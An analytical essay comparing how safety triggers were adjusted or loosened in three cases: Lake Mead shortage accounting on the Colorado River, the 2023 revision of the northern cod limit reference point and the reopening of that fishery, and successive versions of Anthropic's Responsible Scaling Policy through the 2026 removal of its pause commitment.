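Reclamation expected Lake Mead to end 2022 at 1,040.78 feet, with 7,031,000 acre-feet in storage. Adding the missing water gives:

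7,031,000 + 480,000 = 7,511,000 acre-feet

To turn this volume into a level, one can look for a month when the lake held about as much. At the end of May 2022 it held 7,517,000 acre-feet and stood at 1,047.69 feet. A month later it held 7,187,000 and stood at 1,043.02 feet. In this range, then, one foot of lake contains about 330,000 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 71,000 acre-feet. The adjusted volume is 6,000 acre-feet below the May figure, so the adjusted level is:

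1,047.69 − (6,000 ÷ 71,000) ≈ 1,047.61 feet

The Department of the Interior published exactly this figure, as the "operating determination elevation".

| | Expected level | Adjusted level |
|---|---|---|
| Lake Mead, 1 January 2023 | 1,040.78 ft | 1,047.61 ft |
| Tier | 2b | 2a |
| Arizona | 640,000 | 592,000 |
| Nevada | 27,000 | 25,000 |
| California | 200,000 | 0 |
| Total, in acre-feet | 867,000 | 617,000 |

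Both levels lie between 1,025 and 1,050 feet, so the cuts under the 2007 guidelines were the same either way. But the 2019 plan has a threshold at 1,045 feet, between the two levels, so the adjustment reduced the three states' combined obligation by 250,000 acre-feet. California received four-fifths of that reduction. SCGA's *Interior Department Announces Actions to Protect Colorado River System* (2022), a notice to members of a Southern California golf association, had the words "California spared for now" in its headline.

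The result did not depend on the details of the calculation. Lake Mead holds about 7,327,000 acre-feet at 1,045 feet, so crediting the lake with more than about 296,000 acre-feet would have spared California. Allowing for the released water that would have seeped into the lake's banks lowers the adjusted level by only about half a foot.

Reclamation planned to apply the same method to 2024. It expected Lake Mead to end 2023 at 1,021.39 feet, well into Tier 3. Crediting the lake with 480,000 acre-feet would have raised that figure to about 1,029 feet and kept the lake in Tier 2b, which would have saved Arizona another 80,000 acre-feet and Nevada 3,000. A wet winter then raised both reservoirs, and the second adjustment was never used.

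### For and against the adjustment

All seven states had agreed to the method beforehand. In an April 2022 letter to Interior, their representatives supported the smaller release and asked that it not affect the shortage tiers. They reasoned that a decision to protect Lake Powell should not shift the burden of the drought from one group of states to another. Without the adjustment, the Lower Basin would have received 480,000 acre-feet less in its reservoir and then had to give up another 250,000 because the reservoir was lower. The four Upper Basin states, Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, would not have had to give up any more. The 480,000 acre-feet was still in Lake Powell and had not been lost to the drought.

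The accounting could also have worked against the Lower Basin. When Lake Powell is low, the 2007 guidelines allow Reclamation to set releases that even out the two reservoirs. In simplified form, if Powell holds P and Mead holds M, the transfer that makes them equal is (P − M) ÷ 2. Moving 480,000 acre-feet from P to M on paper changes this to:

((P − 480,000) − (M + 480,000)) ÷ 2 = (P − M) ÷ 2 − 480,000

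Reclamation said in the August study that it would calculate any balancing release this way, so in a recovery Lake Mead might have received up to 480,000 acre-feet less than if the release had been based on the two lakes' actual levels. Lower Basin users designing a method purely to avoid cuts would probably have left this part out.

The objection is that users faced smaller cuts than Lake Mead's actual level called for. Nobody downstream could use the water held back in Lake Powell, and Reclamation initially set the 2023 release at 7.00 million acre-feet again, intending to preserve the gain at Powell into 2024. Lake Mead's intakes and turbines depended on the lake's actual level. At 71,000 acre-feet per foot of elevation, the forgone 250,000 acre-feet of cuts would have kept the lake about three and a half feet higher.

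The adjustment partly resembles the harbour council's refusal to count the 4 cm that came from sinking land. The difference is that Interior could eventually send the water down to Lake Mead, whereas a sunken harbour does not rise again.

The adjustment took the form of a redefinition, because Reclamation replaced the indicator with one that required smaller cuts. The 2007 guidelines let Interior depart from normal operations in extraordinary circumstances, and the August study cites that provision for the smaller release. But it cites no provision for the change in how Reclamation counted Lake Mead's water.

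The timing of the agreement is ambiguous. The states agreed to the method about four months before Reclamation made its determination, so they chose it before seeing the August reading. But Lake Mead had already fallen by more than 12 feet since January, to 1,054.69 feet at the end of April, and forecasts from the previous summer had shown that California was getting closer to having to contribute. The three states that stood to owe less under the method were also among those that agreed to it.

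Interior published the expected level, the adjusted level and the reason for the difference together, but some readers mistook the adjusted level for the expected one. A newsletter from the Western States Water Council (2022) gave Lake Mead's projected surface as 1,047.61 feet, and MR Online reported that the lake would drop to near 1,048 feet. A reader of either would have thought the lake was in noticeably better shape than it was.

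This looks more like a defensible settlement between two groups of states than like erosion. The prior agreement, the disclosure and the possible harm to the Lower Basin all support that reading. The remaining doubt is whether the Lower Basin states would have accepted the same accounting if it had triggered California's 200,000 acre-foot contribution instead of postponing it.

### Paying users to save water

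By then the whole schedule was too weak for the drought. In June 2022 Reclamation's commissioner, Camille Calimlim Touton, told a Senate committee that the basin needed to save an additional 2 to 4 million acre-feet in 2023. She gave the states about 60 days to propose a plan and warned that Interior would act if they did not. Tier 3, the deepest tier, yields only 1.1 million acre-feet from the three states. The 250,000 acre-feet at stake in the accounting dispute was between 6 and 13 percent of the savings Touton called for.

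The states missed the deadline. When Interior announced the 2023 cuts on 16 August, an assistant secretary said its measures were necessary "to avoid a catastrophic collapse", according to Greenberg Traurig's *Interior Department Determines 'Tier 2 Shortage Conditions' on Colorado River* (2022). Yet Interior did not impose the additional savings Touton had demanded. Her demand set an amount and a date but, unlike the tier schedule, had no formula for dividing the loss among the states. Interior would have had to divide the loss itself and probably defend that decision in court.

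On the same day, President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included $4 billion for drought relief in the West. In April 2023 Interior published options for imposing cuts without the states' consent. In May the Lower Basin states proposed instead to save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, with the federal government paying about $1.2 billion for 2.3 million of it, or roughly $520 an acre-foot.

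The deal would save an average of 750,000 acre-feet a year over four years, far less than Touton had requested for 2023 alone. The wet winter had made the smaller figure easier to accept. Water News Network's *Reclamation Announces 2024 Operating Conditions for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* describes a return in 2024 to a Level 1 shortage, the mildest under the 2007 guidelines.

The payments did bring in water that the schedule would not have. California's share of the deal was about 1.6 million acre-feet, an average of 400,000 a year, which is twice the contribution it had avoided for 2023. California's large irrigation districts hold some of the oldest rights on the river and could have fought a mandatory cut for years. Paying them was faster than taking the water and arguably fairer, as compensation might have been at Byron Bay.

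But paid conservation is a poor substitute for a trigger. When the lake falls, Congress does not automatically appropriate money and farmers do not automatically agree to sell, and the deal set a total amount of savings for several years rather than a response to each lake level. Payment may also encourage users to hold out the next time they face a similar demand, because the states missed a deadline for unpaid savings and were then offered money. Kydland and Prescott described the same problem on the flood plain, where builders count on the government to protect them.

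### The rules for 2027 and after

The 2007 guidelines expire at the end of 2026, and the states could not agree on a long-term replacement. Axios' *Arizona seeks federal action on Colorado River* (2025) reported that they missed a federal deadline in November 2025. The Colorado River Board of California's *Lower Basin States Advance Plan to Deliver More Than 3.2 Million Acre-Feet* (2026) describes an interim plan, offered by the three Lower Basin states, that would run through 2028. The three states would cut their use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year and save at least another 700,000 acre-feet in total.

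Interior adopted much of this plan on 21 August 2026. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports that both reservoirs had just hit record lows and that their combined contents were the lowest since before Lake Powell began filling in 1963. The department's *Operating Guidelines* (2026) drop the tiers for 2027 and 2028. Arizona must give up 760,000 acre-feet a year, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000, regardless of Lake Mead's level. Each cut is larger than that state's cut under the old Tier 3. The additional 700,000 acre-feet that the states are to save between 2026 and 2028 depends on voluntary agreements.

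A fixed cut does not depend on a reading that could be adjusted, so the dispute of 2022 cannot recur in the same form. But it also removes the automatic response to a worsening drought. If Reclamation projects that Lake Mead will fall below 1,010 feet within a year, Interior must consult the states, the tribes and others about possible action, but the guidelines do not say what action must follow. The one firm limit that remains is that users may not withdraw water they have banked in the lake in a year that begins with the lake below 1,000 feet.

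Lake Powell has a more definite rule. To keep it above 3,510 feet, Reclamation can reduce the year's release to 6.0 million acre-feet, and further if the lake is heading below 3,500 feet. The guidelines list the 480,000 acre-foot hold-back of 2022 among the past actions to consider. Such a reduction would again lower Lake Mead without automatically increasing the Lower Basin's cuts. Interior used special accounting to get this result in 2022, but the rules for these two years already provide for it.

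This change removes the automatic response, but it is hard to call it erosion in the usual sense, because it was public and the states face larger cuts than before. The greater uncertainty begins in 2029. Interior has set a ten-year framework under which it will normally write new guidelines every two years. According to the department's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, the framework allows Lower Basin shortages of up to 3 million acre-feet a year, or 40 percent of the basin's normal 7.5 million. It does not include a fixed schedule of lake levels and cuts like the one the states had had since 2007.

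Nevada sued three days after the decision. The state warned that southern Nevada could lose more than 70 percent of its allocation (Galang, *Nevada Files Lawsuit Against Department of the Interior over Colorado River Operations*, 2026). *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) reports that Nevada wants the court to block the framework and the 2027–2028 guidelines. Arizona asked to join the case on 16 October. It said it remained committed to the Lower Basin agreement but feared that later cuts could effectively dry up the Central Arizona Project (Arizona Water News, *Director Buschatzke Opening Statement on Arizona Filing a motion to intervene*, 2026).

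## The reopening of Canada's northern cod fishery

In October 2023, Canadian government scientists lowered the stock size below which the northern cod of Newfoundland and Labrador counts as critically depleted. This changed the trigger itself, whereas on the Colorado River Reclamation adjusted the reading it compared with the trigger. Eight months later, the fisheries minister ended a 32-year moratorium. The scientists had good reasons for their revision, but the minister reopened the fishery against her officials' advice, so the two decisions should be judged separately.

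### How the size of a stock sets the catch

A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that sets a catch limit from an estimate of a fish stock's size. The estimate is usually of the spawning stock, the total weight of fish old enough to breed. Canadian policy sorts stocks into three zones. A stock below its limit reference point is in the critical zone, where it is suffering serious harm and managers should keep fishing to the lowest possible level. A stock above a higher mark, the upper stock reference, is in the healthy zone. The cautious zone lies between the two.

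A common form of the rule raises the share of the stock that boats may take in a straight line across the cautious zone:

allowed share = maximum share × (stock − limit) ÷ (upper reference − limit)

Suppose the limit is 100,000 tonnes, the upper reference is 200,000 and the maximum share is 12 percent. With a stock of 150,000 tonnes, boats may take 6 percent of it, or 9,000 tonnes.

Canada had only part of such a rule for northern cod. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024), the department's last scientific advice before the reopening, lists a limit reference point but no upper reference point or maximum removal rate. Once the stock rose above the limit, the minister had no formula for how much fishing to allow.

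### The moratorium

The annual catch of northern cod peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. In the early 1990s the stock shrank by more than 90 percent. The government closed the commercial fishery on 2 July 1992, which put tens of thousands of people out of work (AP's *Canada Ends Cod Moratorium After More than 30 Years*).

The closure was never complete. Since 2006 the government has allowed small inshore boats a limited "stewardship" fishery, and reported landings nearly tripled from 4,436 tonnes in 2015 to 12,998 tonnes in 2023. Fishing still killed only a small share of the adult cod each year, and the stock grew until 2016. But the department classed the stock as critical until October 2023, and a catch that grew this much is hard to describe as the lowest possible. This gradual loosening is arguably closer to erosion than anything the scientists did in 2023.

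### The new limit reference point

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's previous model of the stock began in 1983. At a peer review in October 2023, scientists accepted a new model that begins in 1954. According to the department's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024), it adds older landings and tagging records, surveys of juvenile cod, and an index of capelin, the small fish that northern cod depend on for food.

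The additional data allowed them to estimate how the number of young cod depends on the size of the spawning stock. They found that the number levels off as the stock grows, and found little evidence of a stock size below which reproduction breaks down.

Since 2010 the limit had been the average spawning stock of the 1980s, the last period with moderate numbers of young fish. The reviewers considered keeping that average, using the 1970s instead, or using the stock that produces half the maximum number of young. They chose 40 percent of B<sub>MSY</sub>, the spawning stock at which a fishery can sustain its largest catch. This measure accounts for both how many young each spawner produces and how many spawners each young fish eventually adds. It also followed the department's general guidelines from 2009.

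The size of the change follows from the department's figures for 2021. The old model put the spawning stock at 411,000 tonnes, or 0.52 times the old limit. The new model put it at 368,000 tonnes, or 1.16 times the new limit. Dividing gives the limits themselves:

old limit: 411,000 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 790,000 tonnes

new limit: 368,000 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 317,000 tonnes

The limit between the critical and cautious zones had fallen by 60 percent, while the estimate of the stock had fallen by about a tenth. The stock therefore moved from the critical zone to the cautious zone, and the revised figures put it there from 2016 onward. Scientists still estimated a 29 percent chance that it was in the critical zone in 2021.

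The framework report says that the better status came from the lower limit, not from more fish. The 2024 assessment describes the old limit as "roughly 40% higher" than the new one, but the figures above show it was about 150 percent higher. Somebody may have reversed the comparison, since the new limit is about 40 percent of the old.

### For and against the revision

The scientists had new evidence, and outsiders could challenge their interpretation of it. The review included university researchers, a scientist from Norway's Institute of Marine Research and a representative of the conservation group Oceans North. Earlier reviews had recommended most of the changes to the model. The reviewers also settled on the method five months before anyone used it to assess the current stock.

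Oceans North accepted the revision in *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023), and Oceana Canada (2023) was "encouraged" by the new model, although both conservation groups might have been expected to object.

However, people with an interest in a larger fishery had wanted a change. FFAW-Unifor, the union that represents the province's fishers, said in *Turning the Tide* (2023) that it had been pressing for a different model and a different limit. The provincial government said it had helped develop the model, according to NTV's *Advocates ‘cautiously optimistic’ as DFO moves northern cod stock*. Five people from the union and industry groups attended the review. None of this shows that these groups influenced the result, but nobody can know whether a method that raised the limit would have been accepted as easily.

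A more technical objection seems stronger, which is that the limit meant to protect the stock can fall because the stock is doing badly. B<sub>MSY</sub> depends on how fast cod grow and how many die of natural causes. If natural deaths increase, the model calculates a lower B<sub>MSY</sub> and therefore a lower limit, so the same weight of cod appears to be in better condition. The department's own scientists pointed this out in the 2024 assessment.

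The revision was still an update rather than erosion, because it was based on nearly three decades of additional data, followed an existing guideline and came with a clear explanation of its effect. However, it left the department with a limit that can change.

### The decision to reopen

The March 2024 assessment put the spawning stock at 342,000 tonnes, about 1.24 times the limit, with a 22 percent chance of being in the critical zone. The stock had not grown since 2016, capelin were scarce, and the stock had less than a 50 percent chance of growing at any level of catch, including zero.

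| Yearly removals, in tonnes | Chance of being in the critical zone in 2027 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42% |
| 13,517 (the 2023 level) | 47% |
| 20,275 | 49% |
| 27,033 | 52% |

On 6 May the deputy minister's office sent the minister, Diane Lebouthillier, a document with three options, which the union FFAW-Unifor later obtained through a lawsuit. According to the union's *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024), officials recommended keeping the stewardship fishery at 13,000 tonnes. The other two options were a commercial fishery of 15,000 tonnes for inshore boats and Indigenous groups, and one of 18,000 tonnes that also included the larger offshore boats. Officials cautioned that the 18,000-tonne option might increase the risk of the stock falling back into the critical zone.

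A second note, dated 9 May, dealt with the politics. According to CBC's *Federal fisheries minister ignored DFO advice by reopening commercial cod fishery* (2024), the note described the 13,000-tonne option as "based more on scientific advice", said the province's six MPs from the governing Liberal party would support only the 18,000-tonne option, and suggested going to 20,000 tonnes as "a political victory".

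On 26 June Lebouthillier ended the moratorium and set the Canadian limit at 18,000 tonnes. The inshore fleet received about 84 percent and the offshore fleet 6 percent (Government of Canada (2024)). The government authorised 21,317 tonnes in total, including foreign, recreational and other catches.

Oceans North had accepted the new limit reference point but opposed this decision. Its *Northern Cod Decision Repeats Mistakes of the Past* (2024) objected to larger catches and to trawlers fishing a stock "still far from healthy". The fishers' union also opposed the decision, partly because the government had promised inshore and Indigenous fishers the first 115,000 tonnes of the Canadian catch and was now admitting the offshore fleet at 18,000 tonnes. The union asked the Federal Court to suspend the decision. The court refused in October 2024, though FFAW-Unifor's *Court Denies Northern Cod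 Injunction* (2024) reports that the judge considered the conservation question serious and left it for a full hearing.

Lebouthillier's case was stronger than it appears from the two notes. The stock was probably above its limit, so the policy no longer called for the lowest possible catch. Her officials had also assured her that reopening would comply with the Fisheries Act, according to a CBC report excerpted by Saving Seafood (2024). The extra catch would raise the stock's chance of returning to the critical zone by only two or three percentage points, according to the assessment's projections. Food supply and natural deaths mattered much more than fishing. Ministers may also properly consider jobs in coastal towns, which scientists have no mandate to do.

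But the same projections gave the stock a nearly even chance of becoming critical again whatever the minister did, so it was a poor time to allow more fishing. The officials who recommended 13,000 tonnes already knew the revision had shown that the stock was further from danger than people had thought. Noel Cadigan, a former department scientist who had modelled the stock for years, told CBC he was "baffled". The department also abandoned a commitment to update its plan for rebuilding the stock, according to The Independent's *DFO ‘rolling the dice’ with cod fishery announcement, says scientist*.

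Lebouthillier overrode cautious advice, and her recorded reasons were largely political. She did not break a trigger, because the stock was above the limit and Canada had never fixed a catch for the cautious zone. If the rule had included a catch formula for that zone, her decision would have been a clear case of erosion.

### The larger limits of 2025 and 2026

The government raised the Canadian catch limit to 38,000 tonnes in 2025 and to 59,000 tonnes in 2026. The limit reference point in the table is the estimated stock divided by the published ratio of the stock to that reference point.

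| Assessment | Spawning stock, in tonnes | Ratio to limit | Limit reference point, in tonnes | Canadian catch limit, in tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 342,000 | 1.24 | 276,000 | 18,000 |
| 2025 | 524,000 | 2.02 | 259,000 | 38,000 |
| 2026 | 542,000 | 2.28 | 238,000 | 59,000 |

The 2025 increase was harder to defend. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025), scientists estimated that the stock was at twice its limit but saw little prospect of growth. They calculated that doubling the authorised removals would bring a 71 percent chance of decline by 2028 and a 27 percent chance of a return to the critical zone. The government then almost exactly doubled them, to 42,867 tonnes. Cadigan said the increase did not fit the department's precautionary approach and that "it is not easy to reduce these quotas again"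 (Pique Newsmagazine's *Scientists question Ottawa more than doubling cod catch in Newfoundland and Labrador*).

In 2026 Fisheries and Oceans Canada set an upper stock reference for northern cod for the first time, at 80 percent of B<sub>MSY</sub>, twice the limit reference point. The department's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) gives the stock a 70 percent chance of being above the upper reference, and so in the healthy zone.

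That label depends heavily on the limit, which fell by a quarter between the 2023 review and 2026. If the department had kept the limit at 317,000 tonnes, the upper reference would have been 634,000 tonnes and the stock would still be in the cautious zone. Under the old limit of about 790,000 tonnes, it would still be in the critical zone. The department's scientists acknowledge that the stock's apparent status has improved more than the change in the weight of cod alone would justify.

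Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* goes further and denies that cod have increased meaningfully. This is too strong. The published totals for 2025 and 2026 are close, but in 2026 the scientists also revised their estimates for earlier years, after excluding recent tagging data that conflicted with the surveys and catches. They now put the stock at 338,000 tonnes in 2024 and 449,000 in 2025, and on the revised figures it grew by 60 percent between 2024 and 2026. The revision also lowered the 2025 estimate by 75,000 tonnes, which is some evidence that the department does not revise its figures only in the fishery's favour.

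The decline officials had feared in 2024 therefore did not happen. This does little to vindicate the reopening, because capelin became more plentiful than the scientists had expected, which the minister could not have foreseen.

A full harvest control rule would have changed the decisions in both directions. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) describes the 2026 catch as a total harvest rate of 12 percent. Using 12 percent as the maximum share in the formula above, with the upper reference at twice the limit, gives these total catches:

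2024: 12% × (1.24 − 1) × 342,000 ≈ 9,850 tonnes

2025: 12% × 524,000 ≈ 62,900 tonnes

The government authorised 21,317 tonnes in 2024, more than twice the formula's figure, and 42,867 tonnes in 2025, about a third less than the formula would have allowed. The formula's result rose sixfold between those years partly because the stock changed and partly because the estimates were unstable. With the revised estimates for 2024, the formula would have allowed about 17,000 tonnes that year. Such a rule would have limited the minister's discretion, but its results would have been only as stable as the stock assessments it relied on.

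On the day it announced the 59,000-tonne limit, the government also kept the directed commercial fishery for northern Gulf cod, a separate stock, closed until 2029 and capped removals from all sources at 500 tonnes a year. That stock is still deep in the critical zone, so a minister would have had to disregard the limit reference point itself to reopen the fishery. Lebouthillier had to disregard only advice when she reopened the northern cod fishery.

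## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, promised to stop building more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. The company wrote the trigger for stopping, decided whether a model had reached it, and could rewrite it with its own board's approval, whereas in the northern cod fishery scientists set the limit and a minister set the catch. Anthropic kept the promise in its safety framework through three revisions and dropped it in the fourth, in February 2026.

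### The promise of 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels concerned catastrophes that could kill thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Poses no risk of catastrophe, like a chess program or a language model from 2018 |
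| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful (Claude 2, in 2023) |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined |

Anthropic needed one set of safeguards, mostly against theft, before it could train or store a model at a given level, and another, mostly against misuse, before it could release the model. For ASL-3, security had to be strong enough that criminals and terrorists would probably fail to steal the model's weights, and even a state would find the theft expensive. Before a release, leading experts had to have spent many hours trying, without success, to get the model to help cause a catastrophe.

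Under these requirements, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale up exceeded its ability to meet them. It also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming a British government proposal, called the pause commitment perhaps "the most notable aspect" of the company's policy.

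Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a safety margin to allow for progress between tests. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power a developer would need to reach a given ability without any improvement in methods. It aimed to design tests that gave a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and it ran them each time effective compute grew fourfold. If the danger started at 60 units, for example, the tests would give a warning from 10 units upward. In the worst case, Anthropic would test a model just below 10 units, find nothing, and test again just below 40. The second test would give a warning, and Anthropic would stop well short of 60.

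If a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If it found that the test had been too cautious, it could resume training after writing a better test and updating the policy. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place.

The written exception covered an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help with the defence. Ordinary competition did not qualify. Even in such an emergency, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. In a footnote about measuring a model's risk, Anthropic wrote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

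### Looser conditions in 2024 and 2025

On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes some small lapses in the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it did not design the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024, lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. It also replaced the sixfold buffer, a fixed safety margin, with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's abilities. Anthropic explained that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

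Version 2.0 also changed an automatic trigger so that it only prompted further study. Under version 1.0, early signs that a model could copy itself and survive unaided were enough to require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic now thought that the level of these abilities it had first considered did not justify those safeguards.

A larger change appeared in a footnote, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to a competitor's conduct. Williams and Freund trace the clause to this version in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. As worded in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it applies if another developer has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. Because Anthropic would add little to that risk, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It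 would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

The clause no longer mentioned a rogue state or consultation with governments. An ordinary commercial rival could now trigger it, and Anthropic would decide whether one had. The change log for version 2.0 describes what Anthropic considered the most notable changes but omits this one. It also doesn't mention the promise to manage finances for a pause, which by version 2.2 had been reduced to setting "expectations with internal stakeholders about the potential for such pauses". Judging by the change log, Anthropic made both revisions silently.

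In March 2025 Anthropic openly dropped another promise. Version 1.0 had committed it to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, so that there would always be a next trigger. Version 2.1 replaced this with a promise to reconsider all thresholds whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards. The new version specified higher thresholds, for models that could help state weapons programmes or dramatically accelerate AI research, but Anthropic left most of the corresponding ASL-4 safeguards for a future update.

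Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Its one listed change narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded every insider compromised by a state and every "sophisticated" insider, meaning anyone who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights.

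At that point Anthropic still classified all its models as ASL-2. It first used ASL-3 safeguards that same month, according to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic therefore narrowed the security standard no more than 17 days before first having to meet it.

Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. This may well be right, but Anthropic cited nothing learned since it wrote the standard, and the same argument would have applied then. The change was small and public, and nobody outside the company knows whether Anthropic could have met the older wording. Even so, loosening a requirement just before it comes due, for reasons available much earlier, looks more like erosion than a response to new evidence.

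The main trigger nevertheless worked. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it. When Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the weapons risk was low, it activated the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that the risk was high. The safeguards included classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says it improved them to comply. It acted on much less certain evidence than Byron's council, which had precise measurements and still made no determination.

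Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) collects many of the critics' replies. It reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, could recall only one exception to the rule that companies promising expensive safety measures "renege as soon as the bill comes due". ASL-3 is another exception, although not a very demanding one, because Anthropic described the cost as reasonable.

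### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
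| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equivalent interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights; pause training of models at least as capable until security is ready | No general duty to stop |
| Exception | Extreme emergency, in consultation with governments | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | None needed |
| If the evidence about a model is unclear | Pause and investigate | Treat the threshold as passed | Describe the uncertainty in a risk report |
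| Security against theft by states | Make theft expensive (ASL-3) | Required at the highest AI research threshold (ASL-4) | Recommended for the industry |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises for later models. Version 2.2 had anticipated ASL-4 protection for a model that could substantially help expert teams create new biological weapons. Version 3.0 promised protection at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. It only recommended security at roughly SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND.

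Anthropic replaced the pause mainly with promises to explain itself. Every three to six months it must publish a risk report on all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. The report must give Anthropic's view of the overall danger and explain whether the benefits justify it. A separate roadmap sets goals for security and other safety work, but Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments". Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it cannot reach it, which is a sensible rule against erosion, though nothing enforces it.

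Outside review became compulsory only for reports that meet two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and Anthropic must have redacted it so heavily that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The judgment about redaction falls to Anthropic's own executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company consults on policy changes. The board and the trust must both approve a report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from everyone else's models. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

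Anthropic kept a conditional commitment to pause. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk is contained or it loses its lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

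Version 3.0 therefore reversed the burden of proof. It leaves Anthropic free to continue when there is doubt about competitors, whereas doubt about a model led to stronger safeguards under version 2.2.

### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main reason was that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, because the danger depends on all the leading developers together. If a careful company stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company falls behind and loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore argued that a company should not promise to do something that might have this effect. It acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

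However, the competitor clause already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in this situation, provided that it acknowledged the danger and lobbied for regulation. After dropping the pause, Anthropic no longer had to find that a rival had actually been reckless. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic used to hold back unless someone else went first, and is now willing to go first itself. This is slightly unfair, because Anthropic still promises to wait when it is clearly ahead, though that promise lapses once a rival comes close.

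Williams and Freund think keeping the pause and then using the escape clause would have been worse, because Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it was not. But version 3.0 leaves room for the same argument, and the main check on it is approval by the board and the trust.

Critics also dispute whether Anthropic can treat political conditions as outside its control. I.M.J. McInnis, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, argued that leading developers help create the political will whose absence Anthropic regrets. On this view, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, should be telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that if the problem is one of collective action, then by its own logic Anthropic must push harder for regulation than it has.

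### Standards that one company could not meet

Anthropic also argued that it could not meet the higher standards. In its announcement, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0, wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have such security ready by then without something like a pause, possibly for years. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

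The problem with this argument is that a pause commitment is meant for exactly the case in which the safeguards are not ready. In 2023 Anthropic warned that higher levels might require research breakthroughs and promised to wait for them. The prospect of a long wait made the promise hard to keep, as everyone could have expected. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

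The RAND judgement that SL5 is impossible for now also does not fully support Anthropic's case, because version 3.0 reduced SL4 to a recommendation too, and the judgement does not show that SL4 was impossible. SL5 was still relevant, since Anthropic had written in version 2.2 that its highest AI research threshold might require more than ASL-4 security.

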